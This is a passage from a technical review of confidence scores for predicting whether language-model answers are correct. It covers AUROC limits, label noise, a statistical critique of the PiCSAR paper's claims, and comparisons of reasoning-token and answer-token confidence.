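On the fifth model, Ministral3-14B, self-certainty had AUROCs between 0.318 and 0.408, well below chance on every benchmark, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. Reversing the sign of the score would turn the 0.318 into 0.682, slightly better than the 0.652 for prefix consistency on the same model and problems. However, a user would need questions with known answers to find out that the sign should be reversed.

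The meaning of "macro" varies between papers, which can mislead readers who compare them. Iwase and colleagues call their average within problems "macro-averaged", while *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses "macro-AUROC" for the pooled figure and "micro-AUROC" for comparisons within a single response.

### The guessing ceiling on multiple-choice questions

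On a multiple-choice test, some right answers are lucky guesses. No signal from the model's own output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so even an ideal score will have an AUROC below 1.

Althoubi derives the limit by assuming that the model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest. If the chance of guessing right is c, the accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, and rearranging gives

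K = (a − c)/(1 − c)

Known answers make up K/a of the correct responses, and lucky guesses make up the remaining (1 − K)c/a. An ideal signal ranks every known answer above every wrong one, so those pairs count in full. Pairs of a lucky guess and a wrong answer are at chance and count half:

ceiling = K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a)

Gemma-3-12B, which is not a reasoning model, had an accuracy of 0.386 on the four-option questions of GPQA-Diamond. With a guessing rate of c = 0.25, the share of questions it knew, K, is 0.181. About 53% of its correct answers were therefore lucky guesses, and the maximum AUROC is 0.735. Agreement among its samples had an AUROC of 0.605, which is less poor compared with that maximum than with 1.

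The ceiling rises quickly with accuracy and with the number of options. Qwen3-32B in thinking mode had an accuracy of 0.695 on the same benchmark, which gives a ceiling of 0.927. The AUROC of agreement was 0.773, so guessing explains only part of the shortfall from 1. With ten options instead of four, an accuracy of 0.386 would give a ceiling of 0.91, and for open-ended mathematics the ceiling is close to 1. An AUROC on four-option questions is therefore not directly comparable with one on competition mathematics.

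The limit assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses. Althoubi points out that the true limit is lower if the model can rule out some options but not all. It could also be higher, because a model that falls for a tempting wrong option does worse than chance on that question and so makes fewer lucky guesses than the formula assumes. All 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark that Althoubi checked were below the limit, the closest by 0.094.

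### What wrong labels do to AUROC

AUROC also depends on the labels that mark responses as right or wrong. Suppose that 10% of the responses labelled correct are actually wrong and 10% of those labelled incorrect are actually right, with the mistakes unrelated to the score. Then 81% of the pairs are what they seem, 1% are the wrong way round, and 18% contain two right responses or two wrong ones, for which the score is at chance. A true AUROC of 0.80 becomes

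0.81 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.74

A second score with a true AUROC of 0.70 would come out at 0.66. Random labelling errors move every AUROC towards 0.5 and shrink the gaps between scores, but they change the order only by chance in a small sample. Amit and colleagues estimate that if a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, the expected drop in AUROC is about ε|2A − 1|, where A is the true AUROC. For A = 0.80 and 5% wrong labels, the drop is 0.03, about as large as many of the differences between competing scores.

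Grading mistakes distort the results more when they are correlated with the score. If a grader tends to mark long answers wrong even when they are right, and a score also tends to be lower for long answers, the score will seem better at identifying wrong answers than it is, because it is partly predicting the grader's mistakes. Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025) find in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that such shared biases can distort comparisons between scores. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that someone could improve a favoured method's ranking just by choosing how answers are graded.

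Loose grading also occurs in work on mathematics. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) label a response to a GSM8K word problem correct if its overlap with the reference text is at least 0.3 on a standard measure. A solution can share much of its wording with the reference and still reach the wrong number. Their AUROCs range from 0.334 to 0.598. Moderate random grading errors cannot push a useful score below 0.5, so the lowest figures must reflect either a score that really ranks answers in the wrong direction or grading errors that are related to the score.

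Most studies of reasoning models avoid most of these problems by checking only the final number or option letter. However, the grader sometimes cannot extract an answer from a response. Althoubi counts such responses as wrong on multiple-choice questions and notes that they tend to be longer, which makes length look somewhat more predictive than it is.

### Risk–coverage curves

For a system that can decline to answer, a risk–coverage curve is often more useful than a single AUROC. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, starting with the highest scores, and risk is the error rate among those answers. If the five scores of 18.2, 17.5, 17.0, 16.1 and 15.2 came from five different questions, and the third and fifth answers were wrong, the risk would be 0 at 40% coverage, 33% at 60%, 25% at 80% and 40% at full coverage. The curve always ends at the model's overall error rate,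 so two models with the same AUROC can have very different curves. A user who can tolerate 5% errors can read off how many questions the system could answer. The curve may add little for ranking scoring methods. Amit and colleagues found that the prediction rejection ratio, which summarises how quickly errors fall as a system rejects its least confident outputs, was almost perfectly correlated with pooled AUROC.

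## The finding that reasoning likelihood predicts better, and how to test it

Ong and colleagues report in PiCSAR that the reasoning likelihood predicts correctness better than the answer likelihood. They first posted the paper in August 2025 and published it in July 2026. Their main evidence comes from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition mathematics problems. Their appendix gives the same statistics for seven other set-ups, most of which do not favour the reasoning likelihood.

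### How PiCSAR chooses an answer

PiCSAR (Probabilistic Confidence Selection and Ranking) samples k responses to a question and picks the one with the highest sum of reasoning likelihood and forced answer likelihood. The method needs no training. Generation already produces the log-probabilities of the trace, and forcing the answer takes little computation because the model only scores a few tokens after the finished trace. A variant, PiCSAR-N, averages the reasoning term per token and leaves the answer term unchanged.

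Ong and colleagues tested eight set-ups, running each experiment three times. Five used ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (9 billion), and Qwen3 (8 and 32 billion, thinking mode off). The other three used reasoning models: Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on, and two small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model (called R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B below).

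### How much accuracy it gained

When PiCSAR chose among six sampled responses per question, Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.3% on MATH500, compared with 46.3% for majority voting and 50.4% for a single response generated without random sampling. A perfect selector would have scored 72.8%, the share of questions on which at least one of the six responses was right. Averaged over four models, PiCSAR scored 64.5% on MATH500, close to the 65.0% and 65.7% of two reward models, which are networks trained specifically to judge responses.

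The largest gains were on the AIME competitions. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, PiCSAR reached 51.1%, compared with 41.3% for an average single response and 38.3% for majority voting. The abstract's 9.8-point gain is over the average response, and equals about three more correct answers on the 30-question test. The paper gives a standard error of 1.1 points for PiCSAR's score, but it comes from repeating the experiment on the same 30 questions.

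Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger population, so an accuracy near 50% on 30 questions has a standard error of about 9 points. The standard error of the difference between two methods is smaller if both answer the same questions, because a hard question lowers both scores. Miller therefore recommends computing the difference on each question first and then the standard error of those differences. With 30 questions, this method may still understate the uncertainty, because it relies on a normal approximation that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

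The other headline gain, 10.18 points on MATH500, looks unreliable. It compares PiCSAR-N (72.00%) with self-certainty (61.82%) for Llama-3.1-70B. All eight standard errors and four of the eight accuracies in that PiCSAR-N row are identical to those in the row for Qwen3-8B, so a copying error seems likely. The default version of PiCSAR scored 63.67% on the same test, a gain of 1.85 points over self-certainty. In the published abstract, Ong and colleagues replaced the MATH500 figure with a gain of 11.7 points on AIME 2024.

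### Selecting with one term alone

If the reasoning likelihood is the better predictor, selecting responses by it alone should work better than selecting them by the answer likelihood alone. Ong and colleagues ran both ablations on every set-up. With six samples, selecting by the reasoning likelihood gave higher accuracy in 19 of 38 combinations of model and benchmark, and selecting by the answer likelihood did so in the other 19. The reasoning likelihood did better in 11 of 20 combinations for the ordinary models and 8 of 18 for the reasoning models. Many of the differences are small enough to be noise.

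The results depend on the model and the benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reasoning likelihood predicted better than the answer likelihood on all four benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the answer likelihood predicted better for seven of the eight set-ups, by as much as 7 points for Qwen3-32B.

Adding the answer term to the summed reasoning likelihood raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 points across the 38 combinations. This modest gain is consistent with the answer term's small weight in the sum.

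Some of the reasoning likelihood's success probably comes from length. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, selecting answers by the reasoning likelihood summed over tokens gave 53.1% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for the per-token average and 49.3% for the answer likelihood. For the three reasoning models, the average beat the answer likelihood in only 5 of 18 combinations, while the sum beat it in 8.

### The two likelihoods on one plane

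To show what each term contributes, Ong and colleagues plotted Llama-3.1-8B's responses to MATH500 with one likelihood on each axis. They split each axis at its median and computed the accuracy in each quadrant.

| | High answer likelihood | Low answer likelihood | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reasoning likelihood | 71.7% | 62.2% | 9.5 |
| Low reasoning likelihood | 39.0% | 31.6% | 7.4 |
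| Difference | 32.7 | 30.6 | |

Responses with a high reasoning likelihood are about 32 percentage points more accurate than those with a low one, whether the answer likelihood is high or low. The corresponding difference for answer likelihood is only 7 to 10 points. If each quadrant holds about 125 responses, the standard error of each difference is about 6 points. In that case, the reasoning effect is clearly real, but the answer effect could be close to zero.

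Swapping the axes would reverse the conclusion. The table follows the figure's caption, where the second quadrant has high answer likelihood and low reasoning likelihood. The main text describes both the second and third quadrants as having high answer confidence, but the third is low on both measures. The caption is very likely right, since the t-tests on the same model and benchmark also show a larger effect for reasoning likelihood.

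The median split puts half the responses in the "high" group for each term, so the much wider range of the reasoning likelihood can't make its effect look larger. But the split doesn't control for length or difficulty, either of which could produce the same pattern.

### What the t-tests compared

For both the reasoning likelihood and the answer likelihood, Ong and colleagues subtracted the average among incorrect responses from the average among correct ones and divided the difference by its standard error. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, the reasoning likelihood averaged −45.8 for correct responses and −67.4 for incorrect ones, which gives a t-statistic of 9.111. The answer likelihood averaged −4.2 and −5.8. Its t-statistic is 4.753 in the main text but 4.573 in the appendix, and only the second fits the reported p-value. From these two tests they conclude that reasoning confidence is a "significantly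 stronger predictor".

The abstracts do not contain this ranking. Ong and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that correct reasoning chains have significantly higher reasoning and answer confidence, and they dropped "significantly" from the published abstract. In a November 2025 conference abstract, they had singled out answer confidence as a strong predictor of correctness and as the motivation for the method.

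The paper does not state how many responses the tests used, but a t-statistic of 9.111 and the appendix's p-value of 2.00 × 10⁻¹⁸ correspond to a sample of about 500. MATH500 has 500 questions, so the tests most likely used one response per question, even though the model had sampled six.

This makes the responses independent, as a t-test requires, whereas six responses per question would not be. But it also means the tests can't show which term is better at choosing among responses to the same question.

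### Why the larger t-statistic is not enough

A t-statistic depends on the sample size as well as the strength of the effect. With n₁ correct and n₀ incorrect responses,

t = d · √(n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀))

where d, called Cohen's d, is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. For the reasoning likelihood, d is 0.816. With 2,000 responses instead of 500, the same d would give a t-statistic of about 18, and with 100 responses about 4. A t of 9.1 therefore doesn't show that a score is good enough to use.

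Both tests used the same responses, so sample size cannot explain why one term had a larger t-statistic than the other. The ratio of the t-statistics is the ratio of the effect sizes, 0.816 to 0.410. But each test only assesses whether its own term differs between correct and incorrect responses. Both results can be highly significant even if the difference between the two effect sizes is noise. Showing that one term predicts better requires a standard error for the difference between the effect sizes.

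The t-statistic also depends on the shape of the distribution. Log-probabilities can't go above zero but can fall far below it. A few extreme values inflate the standard deviation, which lowers t. AUROC avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

The appendix does not report AUROCs, but it has the numbers needed to estimate them, including the Mann–Whitney U-statistic. U is the number of pairs of one correct and one incorrect response in which the correct one scored higher, so dividing it by the total number of pairs gives the AUROC. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula for t implies about 62,300 pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.724 (45,115/62,300) for the reasoning likelihood and about 0.617 (38,441/62,300) for the answer likelihood.

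The table shows the results of this calculation for all eight set-ups, along with the MATH500 accuracy from selecting among six responses by each term alone. Each cell lists the result for the reasoning likelihood first and the answer likelihood second.

| Model | t-statistic | AUROC (estimated) | Accuracy after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1 / 4.6 | 0.724 / 0.617 | 53.1% / 49.3% |
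| Gemma-2-9B | 9.0 / 9.0 | 0.737 / 0.677 | 45.9% / 46.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.0 / 5.8 | 0.686 / 0.729 | 63.5% / 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.2 / 5.4 | 0.626 / 0.740 | 73.5% / 71.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.0 / 6.1 | 0.611 / 0.762 | 76.5% / 75.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 4.6 / 6.0 | 0.568 / 0.708 | 66.6% / 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 2.7 / 5.0 | 0.534 / 0.684 | 79.2% / 80.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 2.0 / 3.9 | 0.591 / 0.593 | 72.9% / 72.6% |

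Of the models tested, Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the main text, favours the reasoning likelihood most. The reasoning likelihood has the higher AUROC in two set-ups and the answer likelihood in five, and the two are equal for R1-Qwen-7B. The t-statistics sometimes rank the two likelihoods differently. For Llama-3.1-70B, the t-statistics favour the reasoning likelihood while the AUROC favours the answer likelihood. For R1-Qwen-7B, the t-statistics differ by a factor of two even though the AUROCs are equal.

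The last column is more surprising. For Llama-3.1-70B and both Qwen3 models without thinking, the answer likelihood has the higher AUROC, but selecting by the reasoning likelihood gives better responses. These results are compatible because the AUROC here is based on comparing responses to different questions, while selection involves comparing responses to the same question. Perhaps the answer likelihood of these models mostly reflects how hard the question is. Length could also partly explain the selection results, because selecting by the summed reasoning likelihood tends to favor the shortest of the six responses.

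Length could matter for the t-tests too. The averages of −45.8 and −67.4 would result if incorrect traces were 47% longer and their tokens were just as probable. The tests can't rule this out, because they used only the sum.

The advantage of the reasoning likelihood for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500 is fairly well supported, since it appears in the quadrants, the AUROCs and the selection results. It does not extend to most of the other models, and its cause is unclear.

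### When each question has several responses

Using all six responses per question would increase the data from the same benchmark to 3,000 responses, but responses to the same question resemble each other. If a problem is easy for the model, all six traces may be short and confident, and all six answers may be right.

The design effect measures how much information this costs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula, which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

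design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses per question and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same question. If m is 6 and ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5. The 3,000 responses then carry as much information as 600 independent ones, and a standard error that ignores the clustering is too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. If a test on all 3,000 responses had given t-statistics of 9.1 and 4.6, dividing both by 2.2 would leave 4.1 and 2.1. Their order would be the same, but the weaker result would be only just significant.

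The formula is exact for the average of a quantity over all responses. It is also reasonably accurate for comparing correct with incorrect responses if the six responses to a question are usually all correct or all incorrect. If most questions have some of each, much of the comparison is between responses to the same question, so the question's difficulty cancels out and the formula overstates the loss.

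The correlation can be much lower than 0.8. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so the correlation between right-or-wrong outcomes for two answers to the same question is 1/3. Using six answers per question instead of one then cuts the variance of the measured accuracy by 5/9. More answers per question can't cut it by more than 2/3, so any further reduction requires more questions.

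Miller also measured the effect of clustering on real benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was three times as large when it accounted for clustering as when it did not.

### DeLong's test for two AUROCs

The direct test of the claim is whether the reasoning likelihood has a higher AUROC than the answer likelihood on the same responses. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) gave a way to make this kind of comparison for medical images, assuming that the scores underlying each curve follow normal distributions. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, removed that assumption.

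The test starts by giving each response a share. A correct response's share is the fraction of incorrect responses that score lower, and an incorrect response's share is the fraction of correct responses that score higher. In the earlier example, the correct responses score 18.2, 17.5 and 16.1, and the incorrect ones score 17.0 and 15.2. The correct responses therefore get shares of 1, 1 and 1/2, and the incorrect ones get 2/3 and 1. Both groups average 5/6, which is the AUROC.

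The spread of these shares, divided by the number of responses in each group, gives the variance of the AUROC. One then computes the shares for the second score on the same responses. If a response that does well on one score tends to do well on the other, the two AUROCs have a positive covariance. The test statistic is

z = (A₁ − A₂)/√(V₁ + V₂ − 2C)

where A₁ and A₂ are the AUROCs, V₁ and V₂ their variances and C their covariance. As *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains, z approximately follows a normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

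An exact test needs the individual scores, but the summary statistics allow a rough one. For Llama-3.1-8B, a standard approximation gives standard errors of about 0.022 and 0.025 for the two AUROCs. If their covariance is zero, the difference of 0.107 has a standard error of 0.033, and z is about 3.2. A positive covariance, which is likely because both scores are for the same response, would make z larger. The reasoning likelihood probably has the higher AUROC for this model, at least across questions.

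The same calculation for Qwen3-32B gives a z of about −4.2, which is stronger evidence in the opposite direction.

*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* emphasizes that DeLong's test assumes the cases are independent draws from a population, which holds with one response per question but not with six. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a scan shows several arteries of one patient. Nancy Obuchowski extended DeLong's method to such data in 1997, and the Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* provides code that can handle two scores at once. The extension corrects the standard errors, but the AUROC is still pooled.

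*Within-Cluster Resampling Methods for Clustered Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Data* has a simpler remedy, which is to draw one observation from each cluster, compute the AUROC, repeat many times and average the results. With questions as the clusters, this method never compares two responses to the same question, so it would be a sound way to study abstention but could not show which term is better for best-of-N selection.

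### Resampling whole questions

A bootstrap can test either kind of discrimination. It estimates how much a result would vary with a different set of questions by repeatedly drawing new sets from the existing one. To compare the two terms on six responses to each of 500 questions, one would:

1. Draw 500 questions at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Each question brings along all six responses and both scores.
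2. Compute the average within-question AUROC for the reasoning likelihood and for the answer likelihood, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range excludes zero, the two terms probably differ. The bootstrap needs no formula for the covariance, because each draw uses the same responses for both scores. It can also test whether the responses that the two terms select differ in accuracy, which is what matters for best-of-N selection.

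Standard software can get the first step wrong. The R package *pROC* compares AUROCs with 2,000 bootstrap samples by default, but it resamples individual measurements. If each response is a separate row, it will treat six responses to one question as independent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, has a function that resamples whole clusters. One of its listed uses is repeated answers to the same question.

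Neither approach works well with few questions. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual clustered standard errors, which tend to be too small when there are fewer. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. An AIME competition has fewer than 50 questions, even before excluding those that a model always or never solves. Combining several years of AIME would help more than sampling each question hundreds of times.

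### One regression with both terms

Comparing AUROCs shows which term predicts better by itself, but a regression that includes both can show what each adds to the other. Ong and colleagues fitted logistic regressions with the answer likelihood as the only predictor. For Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 0.43, so each additional unit of log-probability multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5.

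A regression with both terms could take this form, for response j to question i:

log-odds of being correct = αᵢ + β₁Rᵢⱼ + β₂Aᵢⱼ

R is the reasoning likelihood and A is the answer likelihood. Each question has its own constant αᵢ, which accounts for its difficulty, so the slopes reflect only differences among responses to the same question.

Comparing β₁ with β₂ requires putting the two terms on a common scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation is about 26 for the reasoning likelihood and about 4 for the answer likelihood, so two equally useful terms would have raw slopes that differ by a factor of about seven. Dividing each term by its typical standard deviation within a question makes the slopes comparable. Each slope then gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in that term.

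Estimating a separate constant αᵢ for each of the 500 questions from only six responses would bias the slopes. Conditional logistic regression avoids this by taking the number of correct responses per question as given. If two of six responses are correct, it estimates how well the scores identify which two, and αᵢ cancels out. Questions whose six responses are all correct or all wrong drop out.

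The claim that the reasoning likelihood predicts better means that β₁ is larger than β₂, and one can test the difference by resampling whole questions and refitting the regression each time. Adding trace length as a third predictor would show how much of β₁ is due to length. If the two likelihoods are strongly correlated within questions, the estimates of their slopes will be imprecise even if together they predict well. A wide interval for the difference would then leave it unclear which likelihood predicts better, and wouldn't show that they are equally good.

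### Correcting for many comparisons

With eight set-ups and several benchmarks, some differences will look significant by chance. If there were no real differences, 38 independent tests at the 5% level would still produce about two significant results on average.

Holm's procedure, from 1979, limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. With m tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/m, the next smallest below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The first p-value that misses its threshold and all later ones count as not significant. The tests do not have to be independent, which matters here because all eight set-ups answered the same questions. The correction only works if it covers every comparison run, and *evalci* ensures this by testing all pairs of models, not just the ones a user chooses to report.

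The table applies the procedure to the rough AUROC tests for MATH500, with the covariance set to zero. A positive difference favours the reasoning likelihood.

| Model | Difference in AUROC | Approximate p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −0.151 | 0.00003 | 0.0063 |
| R1-Llama-8B | −0.140 | 0.00006 | 0.0071 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | −0.150 | 0.0003 | 0.0083 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.114 | 0.001 | 0.0100 |
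| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.107 | 0.001 | 0.0125 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.060 | 0.07 | 0.0167 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.043 | 0.2 | 0.0250 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | −0.002 | above 0.9 | 0.0500 |

Five of the eight differences remain significant, and four of the five favour the answer likelihood. The p-values are approximate, but most are so far from their thresholds that an exact test would probably give the same result. These differences all concern telling questions apart. For choosing among responses to one question, the paper reports only selection accuracies. On MATH500, the reasoning likelihood had the higher accuracy in five set-ups and the lower in three.

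## Reasoning tokens and answer tokens compared in reasoning models

Only three of Ong and colleagues' eight set-ups used reasoning models, and their summed scores confound the choice of region with the effect of length. Zhou and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by keeping the responses, labels and measure fixed and changing only which tokens they average.

### One response, three regions

For each of 258 questions, the data contain 512 responses from each of five open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 4-E4B, Gemma 4-26B and gpt-oss-20b. Sixty of the questions come from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and the other 198 come from GPQA-Diamond. AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond have equal weight, so the AIME questions account for two-thirds of every overall figure. For each response, Zhou and colleagues average the logit gap separately over the reasoning trace,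 the summary that follows it, and the final-answer tokens inside the summary.

For ranking responses to the same question, the answer tokens had the highest AUROC in every model except Gemma 4-E4B, one of the five, where the summary did best. But their overall AUROC was only 0.633, compared with 0.615 for the complete response and 0.610 for the whole summary. The choice of model matters more than the choice of region, since the AUROC for the complete response ranges from 0.529 for gpt-oss-20b to 0.674 for Qwen3-8B.

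For every model, confidence in either the reasoning or the summary tokens separated hard questions from easy ones better than confidence in the answer tokens, as measured by C-index. An AIME answer is a whole number of at most three digits and a GPQA answer is a single letter, so the answer score depends on very few tokens. A long trace has many more tokens where a hard problem can lower the model's confidence, which may be why it ranks questions better. However, this doesn't clearly show that the intermediate steps give the better signal, because the summary contains the answer and comes after the reasoning ends.

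### The opening and the end of a response

The three regions differ greatly in length, so Zhou and colleagues also scored windows of equal length at the start and end of each response. For 1,000-token windows, the table gives the C-index for ranking questions and the AUROC for ranking responses to the same question.

| Model | First 1,000: C-index | First 1,000: AUROC | Last 1,000: C-index | Last 1,000: AUROC | Complete: C-index | Complete: AUROC |
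|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.709 | 0.505 | 0.774 | 0.683 | 0.764 | 0.674 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | 0.502 | 0.769 | 0.652 | 0.758 | 0.647 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.721 | 0.489 | 0.748 | 0.675 | 0.776 | 0.656 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.753 | 0.514 | 0.701 | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.568 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.701 | 0.491 | 0.664 | 0.584 | 0.668 | 0.529 |
| Overall | 0.723 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.740 | 0.615 |

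Using only the first 1,000 tokens ranks questions almost as well as using the complete response, but it is no better than chance at picking out the correct response to a given question. Bulut's probe of the first four tokens had the same weakness. This makes sense if most attempts at a problem start similarly and any errors come later.

The end of a response ranks questions about as well as the opening, so information about difficulty seems to run through the whole text. The opening has the advantage of being available before the model has generated most of its tokens. Very short openings are less useful, with a C-index of 0.578 for the first 100 tokens and 0.691 for the first 500. These figures average the openings of several hundred responses per question, so the opening of a single response would be noisier.

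Shorter windows at the end of the text are slightly better for ranking responses to the same question. The AUROC is 0.639 for the last 100 tokens, 0.638 for the last 500 and 0.611 for the last 30,000, which covers the full text of 98.4% of responses. Among windows defined as a fraction of the response, the last 5% has the highest AUROC, at 0.651. The results vary a lot between the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, with AUROCs from 0.429 to 0.791 for the last 500 tokens.

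Computing confidence from the last 1,000 tokens instead of the complete response raises the AUROC by 0.057 for both negative entropy (0.532 to 0.589) and maximum log-probability (0.528 to 0.585), but by only 0.011 for the logit gap.

The late signal comes at least partly from the text around the answer tokens, since removing the answer tokens from the last 1,000 tokens changed the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.628. The answer tokens may still be informative, because a handful of tokens would hardly affect an average over 1,000. Within the summary, the AUROC was about 0.54 for each of the first two quarters, 0.57 for the third and 0.62 for the last. Zhou and colleagues point out that the content of a summary changes as it goes on, so these figures cannot separate the effect of position from that of content.

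### Early allocation and late vote weighting

Zhou and colleagues use the opening to decide how many responses to sample and the end to decide how much each response's vote should count.

Early allocation samples complete responses to a question and counts those whose first 1,000 tokens have an average logit gap above the model's threshold. It stops after 32 such responses or 256 responses in total. A question therefore gets about 32 responses if nearly all of them have high-confidence openings, and more if fewer do.

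Late vote weighting ranks the responses by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens. The least confident response gets a weight of 1, the next a weight of 2, and so on. The method selects the answer with the largest total weight.

The table gives the accuracy for each combination and the tokens generated as a share of those in 256 responses per question.

| | Majority voting | Late vote weighting | Tokens |
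|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 256 responses | 78.71% | 79.71% | 100% |
| Early allocation | 78.44% | 79.54% | 17.6% |

All of the token savings come from early allocation, which lowers accuracy by 0.27 percentage points under majority voting. The accuracy gain is due entirely to late weighting and is 1.10 points when the two methods are combined.

Most of the saving is possible without a confidence score. Majority voting over a fixed 32 responses reached 78.27% accuracy with 12.5% of the full token use. Early allocation was 0.17 percentage points more accurate but used about 40% more tokens. Its median number of responses per question was also 32 for every model. Zhou and colleagues do not report results for late weighting over a fixed 32 responses, which would show how much early allocation adds to the combined method.

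Only part of the gain from weighting votes by confidence comes from measuring confidence at the end of the response. With early allocation, weighting by confidence over the complete response raises accuracy from 78.44% to 79.13%, and using the last 500 tokens adds another 0.41 points. The total gain was 2.6 points for Gemma 4-E4B and zero for Gemma 4-26B.

A score this weak works better for weighting votes than for selecting an answer on its own. Best-of-N selection by self-certainty, which discriminates about as well as the logit gap, reached only 73.85% with the same 256 responses, almost five points below majority voting.

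### Averaging or multiplying the probabilities

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, compare confidence scores computed from the answer tokens with scores computed from the whole response. They combine the token probabilities either by averaging them or by multiplying them, which ranks responses in the same order as summing their logarithms. They tested nine models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, using equal numbers of right and wrong responses. They scored only one response per question, so their AUROCs compare responses to different questions.

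Only one of the nine models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is a reasoning model. It appears as R1-Llama-8B in the PiCSAR results. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and BBH contains a mix of logic, mathematics and common-sense tasks.

| Model and dataset | Answer, averaged | Answer, multiplied | Whole response, averaged | Whole response, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
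| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 0.764 | 0.773 | 0.565 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.687 | 0.689 | 0.611 | 0.682 |
| Average of nine models, GSM8K | 0.609 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.667 |
| Average of nine models, MATH | 0.742 | 0.739 | 0.690 | 0.790 |
| Average of nine models, BBH | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.593 | 0.636 |

For the reasoning model, the answer had a much higher AUROC than the whole response under both methods. This agrees with the estimates from Ong and colleagues' statistics for the same model on MATH500. But for seven of the eight ordinary models on GSM8K, the whole response had a higher AUROC than the answer under both methods, although the averaged scores were sometimes nearly tied.

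On MATH, whether the answer or the whole response better predicts correctness depends on how the token probabilities are combined. For the same models and responses, the answer leads by 0.05 with averaging, and the whole response leads by 0.05 with multiplication. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of multiplied scores to length, because wrong responses were noticeably longer than right ones. On BBH, where worked examples in the prompt kept lengths more even, the answer leads with both methods.

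The reasoning model's right and wrong responses to GSM8K were also of similar length, but the experiment's design may have caused this. Li and colleagues capped the model's output at about 1,536 tokens and excluded responses from which they could not extract an answer. If the model tends to write more when it goes wrong, this will have removed many of its longest wrong responses. Multiplied scores might do better with a higher limit.

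The paper's own method uses the model's attention weights, which control how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction, to trace back from the answer to the most influential reasoning tokens. It then scores the answer together with at most ten of those tokens. The average AUROCs were 0.613 on GSM8K, 0.695 on MATH and 0.667 on BBH. Discrimination was about the same as with the multiplied answer probability on GSM8K and BBH, and worse on MATH.

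### Models that reason about images

*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) finds that, in models that reason about images, average entropy over the reasoning tokens is a better confidence signal than average entropy over the answer tokens. Higher entropy means less certainty. Each model gave one response per question, generated without random sampling.

The main test, POPE, has 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. HallusionBench has harder questions about illusions, edited images and charts. The models tended to be more confident when they said yes, whether or not they were right, so Singal considers only the "yes" answers and measures how well entropy separates false ones from true ones.

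| Model and benchmark | False "yes" answers | AUROC, reasoning entropy | AUROC, answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, POPE | 34 | 0.647 | 0.492 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, POPE | 35 | 0.759 | 0.716 |
| InternVL3-8B, POPE | 17 | 0.608 | 0.602 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, HallusionBench | 129 | 0.764 | 0.662 |

With about 35 false answers, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so GLM's lead could easily be noise. InternVL3, which wrote a trace for only half of the questions, shows no real difference. The evidence of a difference is stronger for Qwen3-VL, especially on HallusionBench.

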